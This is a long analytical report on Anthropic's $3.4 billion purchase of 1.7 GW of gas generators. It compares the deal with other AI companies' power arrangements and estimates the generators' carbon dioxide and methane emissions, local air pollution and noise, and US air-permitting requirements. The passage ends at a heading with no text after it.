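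The closest publicly known rival is xAI. Since 2024 it has bought or leased dozens of mobile turbines with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The total price isn't public. At the $2,000 per kilowatt Anthropic is paying, 1.5 GW would cost $3.0 billion, but xAI acquired its turbines over time and rents some of them. The FT's claim is therefore plausible, although part of Anthropic's $3.4 billion pays for installation.

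The claim also depends on who counts as an AI company. The developer of the Monarch campus ordered 2 GW of engines from Caterpillar, and the oilfield company ProPetro agreed to buy up to 2.1 GW of generating equipment. Both orders are larger than Anthropic's by capacity.

### Google's purchase of Intersect

Google agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion and take on its debt, and has since completed the deal, according to Dallas Innovates' *TPG Rise Climate Completes $4.75B Sale of Intersect to Google*. Even without the debt, that is 40% more than Anthropic is paying for its generators.

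But Google bought a company, Intersect, which develops large solar and battery projects. The purchase covered the part of the business that builds power supplies alongside data centers, including its team, while Anthropic took on none of OnePWR's staff.

Google bought only part of Intersect. Intersect's investors, including Google, moved the business that sells power through the grid into a new company, IPX Power. IPX has 4.4 GW of solar capacity and 8.8 gigawatt-hours of battery storage operating or under construction. The investment firm TPG, IPX's main backer, valued IPX and the part Google bought at a combined $12 billion, including debt.

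### Who owns the plant, and who carries the risk?

The table compares Anthropic's purchase with four other arrangements. Most of the contracts are private, so the two risk columns are partly based on how such arrangements usually work.

| Company and arrangement | Size | Price | Plant owner | Fuel-price risk | Operating risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: bought generators | 1.7 GW | $3.4 billion, with installation | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
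| xAI: bought and leased turbines | 1.5 GW | Not public | xAI and leasing companies | xAI | Mostly xAI |
| Oracle: buys on-site power from VoltaGrid | 2.3 GW | Not public | VoltaGrid | Probably Oracle | VoltaGrid |
| Google: bought a developer, Intersect | Several projects | $4.75 billion plus debt | Google | Google, but small for solar | Google |
| Amazon: buys nuclear power from Talen | Up to 1.92 GW | About $18 billion through 2042 | Mostly Talen | Talen | Mostly Talen |

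**Owning or leasing generators** gives an AI company the most control and can be very fast. Satellite images commissioned by Cleanview show nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites near Memphis, with foundations for many more. A company that leases turbines can return them once the site is connected to the grid, whereas Anthropic would have to find another use for its generators or sell them. The company running the turbines also takes on the legal risk, and xAI faces a lawsuit over its turbines.

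**Buying power from an on-site supplier.** Anthropic originally planned to do this with OnePWR. VoltaGrid, a Houston company founded in 2020, announced in October 2025 that it would provide 2.3 GW for Oracle's AI data centers. If a generator breaks down, VoltaGrid has to repair it, though Oracle may still lose computing time.

This arrangement works only if the supplier can pay for the equipment. VoltaGrid raised $1 billion from Blackstone and Halliburton in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *VoltaGrid Lands $1B From Blackstone and Halliburton* (2026). Of that, $775 million was new capital, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold part of their stake. VoltaGrid reported orders of about 7.5 GW through 2030, more than four times the capacity OnePWR sold to Anthropic. If OnePWR had found similar backing, Anthropic might have remained its electricity customer.

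VoltaGrid also agreed to buy Propell, which makes its generating systems, and planned two more factories in Texas. It expects to be able to produce about 300 MW of equipment a month. At that rate, producing 1.7 GW would take less than six months, although VoltaGrid would first have to fill its existing orders.

Some suppliers also provide the gas connection. The pipeline company Williams is building a pipeline to its own power plant at Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, according to S&P Global. When one company supplies both the generators and the pipeline, they are more likely to be ready at about the same time.

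But a supplier can't protect its customer from every fuel problem. Oracle made a large deal with Bloom Energy to power Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico, according to Cleanview. Bloom makes fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. After the deal, the state blocked a planned gas pipeline for the site's 2.45 GW power plant, and the project will probably miss its 2027 start date.

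Google bought a developer, so it now has its own team to find sites, arrange permits and build plants, which could help with many data centers. It also bears the cost when a project is late or fails. Anthropic's purchase is a smaller commitment, but Anthropic doesn't gain the same ability to start new projects.

**Some AI companies contract with a nuclear plant or a utility.** In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from Talen Energy, whose Susquehanna nuclear plant is in Pennsylvania. Talen expected about $18 billion in revenue from the contract, which runs through 2042. Amazon pays as it receives the electricity, so that sum isn't directly comparable with the price of Anthropic's generators.

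The Susquehanna plant was already running, so Amazon doesn't have to wait for construction. But its data centers still need grid connections, because the electricity reaches them through the grid. Few existing nuclear plants have this much power left to sell, so other AI companies can't easily copy the deal.

A utility can also add capacity for one large customer. In March 2026, Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of energy storage contracts for the utility DTE Electric to help power an Oracle data center, according to S&P Global. Batteries only store electricity, so the utility still has to generate or buy it. Utilities usually pass changes in fuel costs on to their customers, so a data center supplied this way may bear some of the risk of higher fuel costs.

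**Renting finished computing capacity.** An AI company that rents can still face delays when its provider's power is late. In September 2025, Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion deal with Nebius, which rents out AI computing capacity. Nebius planned to deliver the capacity in nine stages, seven of which depend on a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey, according to Cleanview. Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for that plant.

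Anthropic still gets most of its power through landlords and cloud providers. Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 GW, or about a quarter of the power, at the specific sites where Anthropic has contracted for computing. The estimate probably leaves out the OnePWR generators, because they have no announced site.

### The count of 177 GW

Anthropic's purchase is small compared with the gas plants that developers have proposed for data centers. *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), a study by Better Data Center Project and the environmental law group Earthjustice, counted 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to US data centers, equivalent to 23% of the country's peak electricity demand in 2025. Anthropic's 1.7 GW is about 1% of that planned capacity.

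Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) builds on lists of projects from Global Energy Monitor, the Environmental Integrity Project, Cleanview and the FracTracker Alliance. The group then checked permits, news reports and other public documents, and added its own analysis. It has published the full list, so others can check individual projects.

The study comes from two organizations that oppose much of this construction, and Better Data Center Project has also estimated that Anthropic's power use could cause large emissions. But the study's total doesn't seem inflated, since other researchers have published both higher and lower totals.

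| Source of the count | Date | Area | Planned capacity | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | March 2026 | World | 114 GW | 7.5 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor | August 2026 | US | 189 GW | 16.9 GW |
| *The AI Gas Rush* | October 2026 | US | 177 GW | Not given |
| Cleanview | October 2026 | US | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | World | 181 GW (165 GW in the US) | Not given |

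The figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

*The AI Gas Rush* used data from Global Energy Monitor, so it isn't surprising that their totals are close. Cleanview, another of the study's sources, has a lower figure, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on how firm a plan has to be before researchers include it.

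Nine of the projects in *The AI Gas Rush* are 4.5 GW or larger, and together they make up at least 40.5 GW, or 23%, of the 177 GW total. If developers built all nine, the plants would be nine of the ten largest in the United States.

### How much of it will developers build?

Probably well under half of the 177 GW of proposed US gas capacity will go into operation. About 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically done so, according to Michael Thomas, Cleanview's founder, in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Thomas expects only 20% to 25% of the current proposals to start operating, because many depend on uncertain data center projects. That would be about 35 to 44 GW.

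Even that may be too high for data centers, because Thomas was talking about all 378 GW of gas plants proposed in the United States, and the ones for data centers are at an earlier stage on average. By Martos's figures, developers had started construction on 9% of the capacity planned to power data centers directly, compared with 19% of the rest. Some of that difference may be due to how new the data center proposals are, since their total nearly doubled in the first half of 2026.

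Some proposed projects show little sign of being built. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the rush to supply AI companies had produced "phantom projects". Fermi America describes its Project Matador as under construction, but according to Cleanview, satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. Fermi couldn't raise the money to build because it had no tenant for the data center. Proctor (2026) reported in *One Nuclear Signs Deal for 2.88-GW Gas-Fired Plant* that ONE Nuclear Energy announced a 2.88 GW gas plant in Louisiana after signing a letter of intent that would give it control of the site.

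Forecasts for 2030 are much lower than 177 GW. The IEA, for example, forecasts 15 to 27 GW worldwide. The energy research firm Enverus expects on-site generation to need over 1.3 billion cubic feet of additional gas a day by 2030. That would fuel roughly 8 to 11 GW of generators running at 60% to 80% of capacity, at the fuel use assumed earlier for Anthropic's generators.

Construction has sped up, though, so the lowest forecasts may prove too cautious. Earlier in 2026, Cleanview forecast that data centers with their own power would reach only 5 GW by the end of 2027 if many projects ran late, or 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant finished on time. By October it counted 4.9 GW of on-site gas projects already operating, according to Newsroom America, but that count may not measure exactly the same thing as the forecast.

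Anthropic reportedly has its generators on order, which puts it further along than most proposals in that respect. Developers haven't named a turbine or engine manufacturer for two-thirds of the gas capacity planned worldwide, Axios reported from Global Energy Monitor's research, and many of those projects have a proposed site but no machines. Anthropic hasn't announced a site, and the trackers list projects by location, so the 177 GW may not include its 1.7 GW unless OnePWR had already proposed a plant that would use the same generators.

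## How much greenhouse gas could the generators emit?

Running at 80% of capacity, Anthropic's generators would emit about 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Methane, the main component of natural gas, would add to the warming when it escapes unburned. Anthropic has not published an estimate, and actual emissions will depend heavily on how much the generators run.

### Carbon dioxide from the exhaust

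Burning one MMBtu of natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide. At 8.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, the fuel use assumed earlier for the cost estimate, the sum is

11.9 million MWh × 8.5 MMBtu × 53 kg ≈ 5.4 million tonnes a year,

or about 450 kg for each megawatt-hour.

If the machines are simple-cycle turbines, they might need 10 MMBtu of fuel per megawatt-hour and emit 6.3 million tonnes. This fuel estimate is slightly higher than Solar Turbines' published figures imply, because turbines are less efficient at part load and a plant with spare machines seldom runs all of them at full output.

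| Use of the generators | Engines (tonnes of CO2 a year) | Turbines (tonnes of CO2 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Main supply, 80% capacity factor | 5.4 million | 6.3 million |
| Main supply, 60% capacity factor | 4.0 million | 4.7 million |
| Supporting the grid, 500 hours a year | 380,000 | 450,000 |
| Backup, 30 hours of testing a year | 23,000 | 27,000 |

Whether the generators are the main supply or backup changes their emissions more than 200-fold, while the type of machine changes them by less than a fifth. If Anthropic used engines as the main supply for three years, running them at 80%, and then kept them as backup, they would emit about 16 million tonnes of greenhouse gas over 20 years. Running them at 80% for all 20 years would emit about 107 million tonnes.

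A Harvard study estimated the emissions of 403 of the largest US data centers at 25.7 million tonnes between May 2024 and April 2025 (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). Anthropic's generators could emit about a fifth as much.

### Methane

A tonne of methane from fossil fuels warms the planet about as much as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 83 tonnes over 20 years, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The 20-year figure is higher because most methane breaks down within a couple of decades, while much carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

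Some of the methane would escape from the generators themselves. In a piston engine, gas collects in small gaps and along the cool cylinder walls, where the flame doesn't reach it, and leaves with the exhaust. Engineers call this methane slip. It is worst in lean-burn engines, which mix the gas with extra air to save fuel and reduce other pollutants. Caterpillar's large gas generators generally use lean-burn engines.

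In its reporting rules for the oil and gas industry, the US Environmental Protection Agency assumes that a four-stroke lean-burn engine releases 0.522 kg of methane per MMBtu of fuel, nearly 3% of the methane it takes in, and that a turbine releases 0.004 kg. These factors come from measurements of gas-compressor engines, many of them old, so new generators may emit less. But the catalysts that clean other pollutants from engine exhaust remove little methane.

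Methane also leaks from wells, processing plants and pipelines before the gas reaches the generators. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated from field measurements that 2.3% of U.S. gas production escapes. At that rate, about 0.42 kg of methane leaks for every MMBtu of gas the generators burn.

The table adds both sources to the carbon dioxide emitted at an 80% capacity factor. It expresses methane as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

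| Million tonnes a year (CO2 equivalent) | Engines, 100 years | Engines, 20 years | Turbines, 100 years | Turbines, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Methane slip | 1.6 | 4.4 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Leaks before the plant | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Total, rounded | 8 | 13 | 8 | 10 |

Engines burn less gas than turbines, but the unburned methane that escapes in their exhaust (methane slip) cancels that climate advantage over 100 years and more than cancels it over 20. If Anthropic bought new engines with half the assumed slip, engines and turbines would cause roughly equal warming over 20 years.

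The leakage estimate depends on where the gas comes from. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) found leakage of 0.75% of production in one rich gas region and 9.6% in a fast-growing oil region. For the engines, those rates would add between 0.4 million and 5.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, based on methane's warming effect over 100 years. The upper figure is probably too high for the gas alone, since wells in an oil region exist mainly to produce oil and some of their methane should be attributed to it. Even so, a site supplied from Appalachia would probably have much lower methane emissions than one supplied from West Texas.

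### How other power sources compare

The next table covers only carbon dioxide from power plants, for the same 11.9 TWh. The grid average of 767 pounds per megawatt-hour is the federal figure that Better Data Center Project uses.

| Source of electricity | CO2 per MWh | CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbines | 530 kg | 6.3 million tonnes |
| Anthropic's generators, if engines | 450 kg | 5.4 million tonnes |
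| Average US grid | 348 kg | 4.1 million tonnes |
| New combined-cycle plant | 334 kg | 4.0 million tonnes |
| Solar and batteries, with 5% from gas engines | 23 kg | 0.3 million tonnes |

A combined-cycle plant would emit about 1.4 million tonnes a year less than the engines. It would also have almost no methane slip, though some gas would still leak before reaching the plant.

Solar panels and batteries would cut emissions far more, but the plant would have to be very large. Generating 11.9 TWh would take about 5.4 GW of panels if they averaged 25% of their maximum output. Supplying the load through 16 hours without enough sun would take roughly 22 GWh of batteries, about two and a half times the storage that IPX Power, the company spun out of Intersect, has operating or under construction. Winter and long cloudy spells would require more panels or more gas. Making the equipment also causes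 emissions, perhaps 50 to 100 kg per megawatt-hour over its life, so the table somewhat understates solar's emissions.

Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) scored similar choices on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −9.0 to a permanent off-grid plant running only on gas, −2.2 to a plant with investment split evenly between gas and renewables, and 3.4 to a 95% clean plant with backup gas. The highest score, 7.1, went to a grid connection combined with investment in new nuclear or advanced geothermal power. The scores don't measure tonnes of greenhouse gas. Rhodium gives particular credit to options that add clean power plants nobody would otherwise build.

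### An estimate for all of Anthropic's US power

Better Data Center Project estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's US electricity use could cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of emissions in 2028. Its middle estimate of 32 million tonnes is about six times the carbon dioxide calculated here for the generators.

According to KIberblick's *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas* (2026), a German commentary on the study, the group started with Anthropic's computing contracts, which it pieced together from stock market filings, partners' announcements and news reports. It counted about 15 GW in total and could tie 5.9 to 9.6 GW to particular US sites. For each site, it then worked out whether the additional electricity would come from gas generators on the site, new gas plants on the grid, or existing plants that could produce more. It estimated that about 87% of the electricity would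 come from gas, 11% from coal, and none from wind or solar.

That last result depends on which power plants respond to new demand. Wind and solar already supply a substantial part of American electricity, but they normally produce as much as the weather and the power lines allow, because their fuel is free. Nuclear plants also run close to full output most of the time. When a data center switches on, these sources usually can't produce more, so a gas or coal plant burns extra fuel to meet the demand. Economists call that plant the marginal generator. Better Data Center Project assigns new demand to the marginal generator unless the customer has paid for new clean power.

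This method is reasonable for 2028, when there will have been little time to build power plants in response to Anthropic's demand, but it is weaker for later years. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, modeled growing data center demand in *Powering Data Centers* (2024) and found that it leads to new gas plants and, in some regions, new solar farms. The mix depended on government policy, companies' purchases of clean power and how flexible the data centers were. Congress has since repealed tax credits for wind and solar, so EPRI's results may be too favorable to solar.

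How the generators compare with the grid also depends on the method. They emit about 29% more carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than the average grid. But Better Data Center Project puts the average for Anthropic's sites at 469 to 488 kg (1,033 to 1,076 pounds) per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the engines' 450 kg. If Anthropic used the generators instead of drawing on a grid that would burn more coal and gas to supply it, its carbon dioxide emissions might hardly change, though methane slip would add to the engines' greenhouse gas emissions.

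Several parts of the estimate are uncertain:

- **Power use.** At the study's emission rates, 17 million tonnes corresponds to an average draw of about 4 GW and 38 million to about 9 GW. The high estimate therefore needs the data centers to use nearly all of their 9.6 GW around the clock.
- **Delays.** The group assumes that the contracted capacity will be running in 2028. Many data centers and gas plants open late, which would lower that year's emissions.
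- **Landlords' clean power.** Much of Anthropic's computing runs in data centers belonging to Amazon and Google, which buy large amounts of clean electricity. The study attributes no grid renewables to Anthropic, so it seems to give no credit for these purchases. Some credit would be fair if the landlords buy more clean power because of Anthropic's demand.
- **Unplaced contracts.** The study leaves out contracts that it couldn't tie to a US site, so Anthropic's full emissions could be higher than its range.

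The group also says that Anthropic "could exceed" the combined 32.9 million tonnes of emissions from electricity purchased by Meta, Microsoft and Google. That is true only toward the top of the group's range. The comparison is also uneven, because the three companies' figures are based on the average mix of each local grid, while most of Anthropic's estimate is based on marginal plants. Applying the US average to the three-quarters of Anthropic's power that comes from the grid would lower the middle estimate from 32 million tonnes to about 25 million.

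Experts have argued for years over how to match power plants to a company's electricity use. Heatmap's *The Obscure Philosophical Battle That Could Reshape the Clean Energy Economy* describes a dispute over new reporting rules that has divided the large technology companies and academics. The Harvard study shows how much can depend on such choices. An earlier version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), attributed more than 52 million tonnes to the same number of data centers over the same period, about twice the published figure. Different estimates of electricity use can't explain much of the gap, because the earlier version put emissions at about 561 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the published totals work out to about 313.

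Better Data Center Project has published its data for each site, so anyone who prefers other assumptions can redo the calculation.

### Does the estimate include these generators?

The study probably doesn't include the purchased generators, at least not knowingly, in its 2.5 GW of on-site gas, because all of that capacity is at known sites. It mentions the $3.4 billion purchase separately, as evidence that Anthropic buys fossil-fuel equipment directly.

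Other projects could account for most of the 2.5 GW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, reports that Anthropic has a deal for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, which supplies small gas generators. It also expects more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation at Anthropic's main Texas campus, which Google supports financially. Together these come to more than 1.8 GW. The SpaceX data centers near Memphis that Anthropic rents also rely on gas turbines.

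However, Anthropic could be planning to install the OnePWR generators at that Texas campus, in which case the study may already count them as part of the campus without identifying them. OnePWR is a Texas company, and the generators' 1.7 GW would fit a site that needs a little over 1.5 GW. But the similar sizes are weak evidence, and the campus's developer may have ordered its own equipment.

The 5.4 million tonnes may therefore overlap with the study's 32 million, so the two figures can't simply be added. If the generators serve a data center that the study already covers, they mostly replace electricity already counted in the study. If they power a new project or one of Anthropic's contracts without a known site, their emissions add to the study's total.

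### Would the generators have run anyway?

OnePWR had already ordered the generators, and Anthropic first planned to buy the electricity they would produce. Buying the generators instead probably had little effect on how much gas they will burn.

Suppose instead that Anthropic had backed out of the purchase and OnePWR had canceled its order. Caterpillar could probably have sold the same production slots to another buyer. If that buyer had run the generators as heavily, Anthropic's purchase would add almost nothing to emissions in the first few years.

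But the buyer who lost out still needs power. It may order new generators for later delivery, connect to the grid, or give up on its project. Strong orders also encourage Caterpillar to expand its factories further. So over time, a purchase of 1.7 GW probably leads to some additional gas generators, but less than 1.7 GW of them, because a longer queue and higher prices drive some customers to other options. Nobody has measured how much of the capacity is additional, but if half of it were, the added carbon dioxide would be about 2.7 million tonnes a year.

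The sale might also have diverted the generators from a cleaner use. OnePWR's March plans with Caterpillar and Vero3 included capturing carbon dioxide at a 500 MW site. If 500 MW of these generators had gone there and capture equipment had caught 90% of their carbon dioxide, emissions would have been about 1.4 million tonnes a year lower. No one has linked the generators to that site, and companies drop many carbon capture projects before building them. Still, the accounts of Anthropic's deal mention no capture equipment.

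Some critics have attributed all of the generators' pollution to Anthropic. The day after the Financial Times report, the campaign group Climate Power published *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), which cites the group's own tracker of air pollution from data centers. Most of the generators haven't been delivered, and there is no sign that Anthropic is running any of them, so "is now" goes too far. The claim is more reasonable as a warning about what the generators could emit at full use.

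The argument that someone else would have bought the generators also has limits. Nearly every buyer in a crowded market could make it, and their combined demand is why Caterpillar is expanding. Anthropic will also decide how long the generators run and whether to replace them with cleaner power once it can.

### What Anthropic has said about climate

Worland wrote in TIME, the day after the shares began trading, that Anthropic is relying on gas for its data centers but "isn't talking much about the climate implications". According to KIberblick, the company does say on its infrastructure page that much of its new electricity comes from natural gas, because gas is available quickly and can follow changes in demand. Anthropic also says there that it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power and is planning renewable projects in regions with good conditions for them.

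Anthropic's policy proposals have also favored some clean sources. In July 2025, the company asked the US government for faster permits for geothermal, natural gas and nuclear projects. The request didn't include wind or solar, which developers can usually build sooner than nuclear plants.

The company has said much less about how much it emits or when its emissions should fall. As of August 2026, it had published no emissions figures, sustainability report or net-zero pledge (a commitment to cut emissions and balance whatever remains), and neither had OpenAI, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic promises to address the environmental impacts of its data centers, but the example it gives is water-efficient cooling.

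Anthropic's known arrangements for renewable power are all outside the United States. Better Data Center Project found one in Norway, connected with a $4.7 billion data center lease from Bitdeer, and one in Canada, connected with EverWind's plan for a data center campus and renewable power in Nova Scotia. Neither would reduce emissions from gas generators in the United States. By contrast, S&P Global reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had together contracted about 135 GW of clean energy capacity. Those companies' emissions have still risen as they build for AI, and Microsoft's total is about 23% above its 2020 level.

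Anthropic may be preparing to buy more clean power. It hired three people with experience in clean power and grid strategy in March and April 2026, according to OraCore, and posted a listing for an accounting job that mentioned power purchase agreements and renewable energy credits. But hiring is weak evidence of future contracts, and the company also needs such staff to report its emissions.

Anthropic has also joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Removing the 5.4 million tonnes the generators could emit each year would cost about $1.1 billion at $200 a tonne, a fairly optimistic price for long-lasting removal. That is more than the $950 million estimated earlier for producing the electricity.

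Climate writers tend to blame the gas purchases on haste. In *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, Joshi (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of Elon Musk's gas-powered data centers and blamed "panic and impatience" for the worst effects of the data center boom. KIberblick accepts that gas is quicker to obtain, but argues that a large electricity user should help pay for one new kilowatt-hour of renewable power for every additional kilowatt-hour it gets from gas. For Anthropic's generators, that would mean about 5.4 GW of new solar panels, under the assumptions used above. To meet that standard, the panels could be anywhere on the grid and wouldn't need batteries, so Anthropic could take the generators now and still offset much of their effect.

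### Will Anthropic have to publish its emissions?

California now requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions, including those from outside California. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that the company was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, to measure its footprint and comply. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has filed a report. Better Data Center Project published its estimate six days after the deadline and relied on contracts rather than emissions figures from the company.

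A report may leave out most of Anthropic's emissions anyway. Scope 1 emissions come from sources that a company owns or controls, Scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers. Anthropic rents much of its computing, so it could choose to count those data centers' emissions as Scope 3. A California law was due to require Scope 3 reports from 2027, but on 9 November a federal appeals court found that this requirement likely violates the right to free speech, and it is on hold. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) noted that the ruling could make AI's full footprint harder to track.

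Owning generators could therefore make some of Anthropic's emissions more visible. If Anthropic runs the generators itself, the carbon dioxide and unburned methane they release fall under Scope 1, which California requires it to report. If it transfers them to a landlord and rents the finished data center, it might be able to count the same emissions as Scope 3 and leave them out of its report. Leaks from wells and pipelines would be Scope 3 either way.

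## What could it mean for people living nearby and for household energy bills?

The effect on neighbors will depend mainly on where Anthropic puts the generators, and it hasn't named a site. A plant half a mile from a suburb would affect far more people than the same plant on a West Texas ranch. The effect will also depend on how many generators are at each site, how many hours they run, their pollution controls and the local air quality.

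### Pollution and noise

Gas engines and turbines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx) because their heat makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. One of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways, and long-term exposure raises the risk of heart and lung disease. NOx also reacts in the air to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and fine particles that can get deep into the lungs. The exhaust also contains some fine particles, carbon monoxide, and formaldehyde, a carcinogen.

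Manufacturers can limit NOx by keeping the flame cooler, usually by mixing the gas with extra air. Operators can remove most of the rest with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). They spray ammonia or urea into the exhaust, and a catalyst turns the NOx into nitrogen and water. A different catalyst removes much of the carbon monoxide and formaldehyde.

The table shows estimated yearly NOx emissions from 1.7 GW of generators running at an 80% capacity factor. Amounts are in short tons (2,000 pounds), the unit used in US air permits. The emission rates are assumed values typical of new equipment.

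| Machines | Assumed NOx rate | NOx a year |
|---|---|---|
| Engines without SCR | 0.5 grams per horsepower-hour | 9,100 tons |
| Turbines without SCR | 15 parts per million (ppm) | 3,300 tons |
| Engines with SCR | 0.05 grams per horsepower-hour | 910 tons |
| Turbines with SCR | 2.5 ppm | 550 tons |

For the turbines without SCR, 15 ppm works out to about 0.055 pounds per MMBtu of fuel, so the sum is

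11.9 million MWh × 10 MMBtu × 0.055 pounds ÷ 2,000 ≈ 3,300 tons.

The second-largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the most recent reporting year, according to NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in the civil rights organization's lawsuit against xAI. Anthropic's generators would emit roughly that much if they all went to one site, even with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to control NOx. Without SCR, they would emit 4 to 12 times as much.

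Formaldehyde emissions depend more on the type of machine. Turbines totaling 1.7 GW would emit about 50 tons a year at the rate the plaintiffs allege for xAI's turbines. By the EPA's standard emission factors, lean-burn engines without a catalyst release roughly 70 times as much formaldehyde as turbines burning the same amount of fuel. Those factors come from older engines, but a plant with several hundred engines would need catalysts to control formaldehyde too.

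Noise also increases with the number of engines. At the same distance, 680 identical engines are about 28 decibels louder than one, which most people would hear as roughly seven times as loud. The sound fades by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, but more slowly near a plant that covers a large area. Enclosures and exhaust silencers reduce the noise.

### Which air permits would the plant need?

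Under the Clean Air Act, a developer must get a permit before it builds a large source of air pollution. State agencies usually issue these permits through a process called New Source Review. They normally count what a plant could emit if it ran at full output all year, unless the developer accepts a legally binding limit. By that measure, the 1.7 GW of generators would emit between about 690 and 11,400 tons of NOx a year.

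Where the air meets federal standards, a plant of engines or simple-cycle turbines generally counts as a major source if its emissions reach 250 tons a year. The developer must then use computer models to show that the plant won't push pollution above those standards. The developer must also install the best available controls, taking cost into account, which for a plant this size would probably include selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

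In places that fail the smog standard, the threshold ranges from 100 tons down to 10 in the worst areas. A developer there must use stricter controls and obtain offsets, which are emission cuts at other polluters nearby.

Splitting the generators among several sites could allow simpler permits. If the turbines had SCR and were divided equally among three sites, each site could emit about 230 tons, just below the 250-ton threshold. Texas has a standard permit for smaller power plants that sets conditions in advance and is much quicker to get. But the other pollutants would also have to stay below their thresholds.

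A major permit often takes a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026), though an xAI subsidiary got one less than seven months after applying in August 2025. If Anthropic has no permitted site yet, its first generators may well arrive before it can legally install them. However, OnePWR or a data center developer could already hold a permit.

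A major plant also needs an operating permit, which gathers all its air pollution rules into one document. Developers can usually apply for it after the plant starts running, so it rarely delays construction.

### How have the rules changed?

Federal regulators have made it easier to build gas plants for data centers. In September 2025, the EPA told developers they could build foundations, steel frames and outer walls before receiving a major permit, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. They still couldn't install the generators or pour the generators' foundations.

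In May, EPA (2026) proposed a rule that would also let developers install some cement pads, wiring and piping before getting an air permit. Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits* warned that this would increase the pressure on regulators to approve the permits. That concern seems reasonable, since it's harder to refuse a permit for a plant that is already partly built.

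The EPA also set new NOx limits for turbines in January 2026. The strictest limit, 5 ppm, applies to very large turbines that run often, and the agency expects them to need SCR. Caterpillar's Titan turbines are in the medium class. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) limits those to 15 ppm if they run at more than 45% of capacity and 25 ppm if they run less. If Anthropic bought turbines, probably only its permit would require it to add SCR. Piston engines have separate standards.

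The rule covers turbines whose construction began after 13 December 2024. OnePWR ordered its generators around that time. If the order came before the cutoff and legally counts as the start of construction, turbines of this size would fall under a 2006 limit of 25 ppm.

Environmental groups objected to the new limits, which Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) called "far weaker" than those the EPA proposed in 2024. The EPA estimates that the rule will cut NOx by up to 296 tons a year by 2032, apparently compared with the older rules rather than the 2024 proposal. That is a small cut for the whole country, since a single 1.7 GW turbine plant running at 15 ppm would emit 11 times as much.

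The rule also created a category for temporary turbines, which can stay at a site for up to 24 months with an emissions limit of 25 ppm and much less monitoring. An owner can't extend the exemption by replacing one temporary turbine with another. The category might help a developer that needs power only until its grid connection arrives, but the developer would still need the construction permit.

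In July, the EPA proposed changing the public participation requirements for smaller permits and issued new guidance on offsets, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Texas runs its own permitting program under federal approval, so changes like these can affect plants there. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on the power grid, lets ERCOT require large data centers to cut their grid use or switch to their own backup generators in an emergency, which could mean extra hours of pollution.

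### The dispute over xAI's turbines

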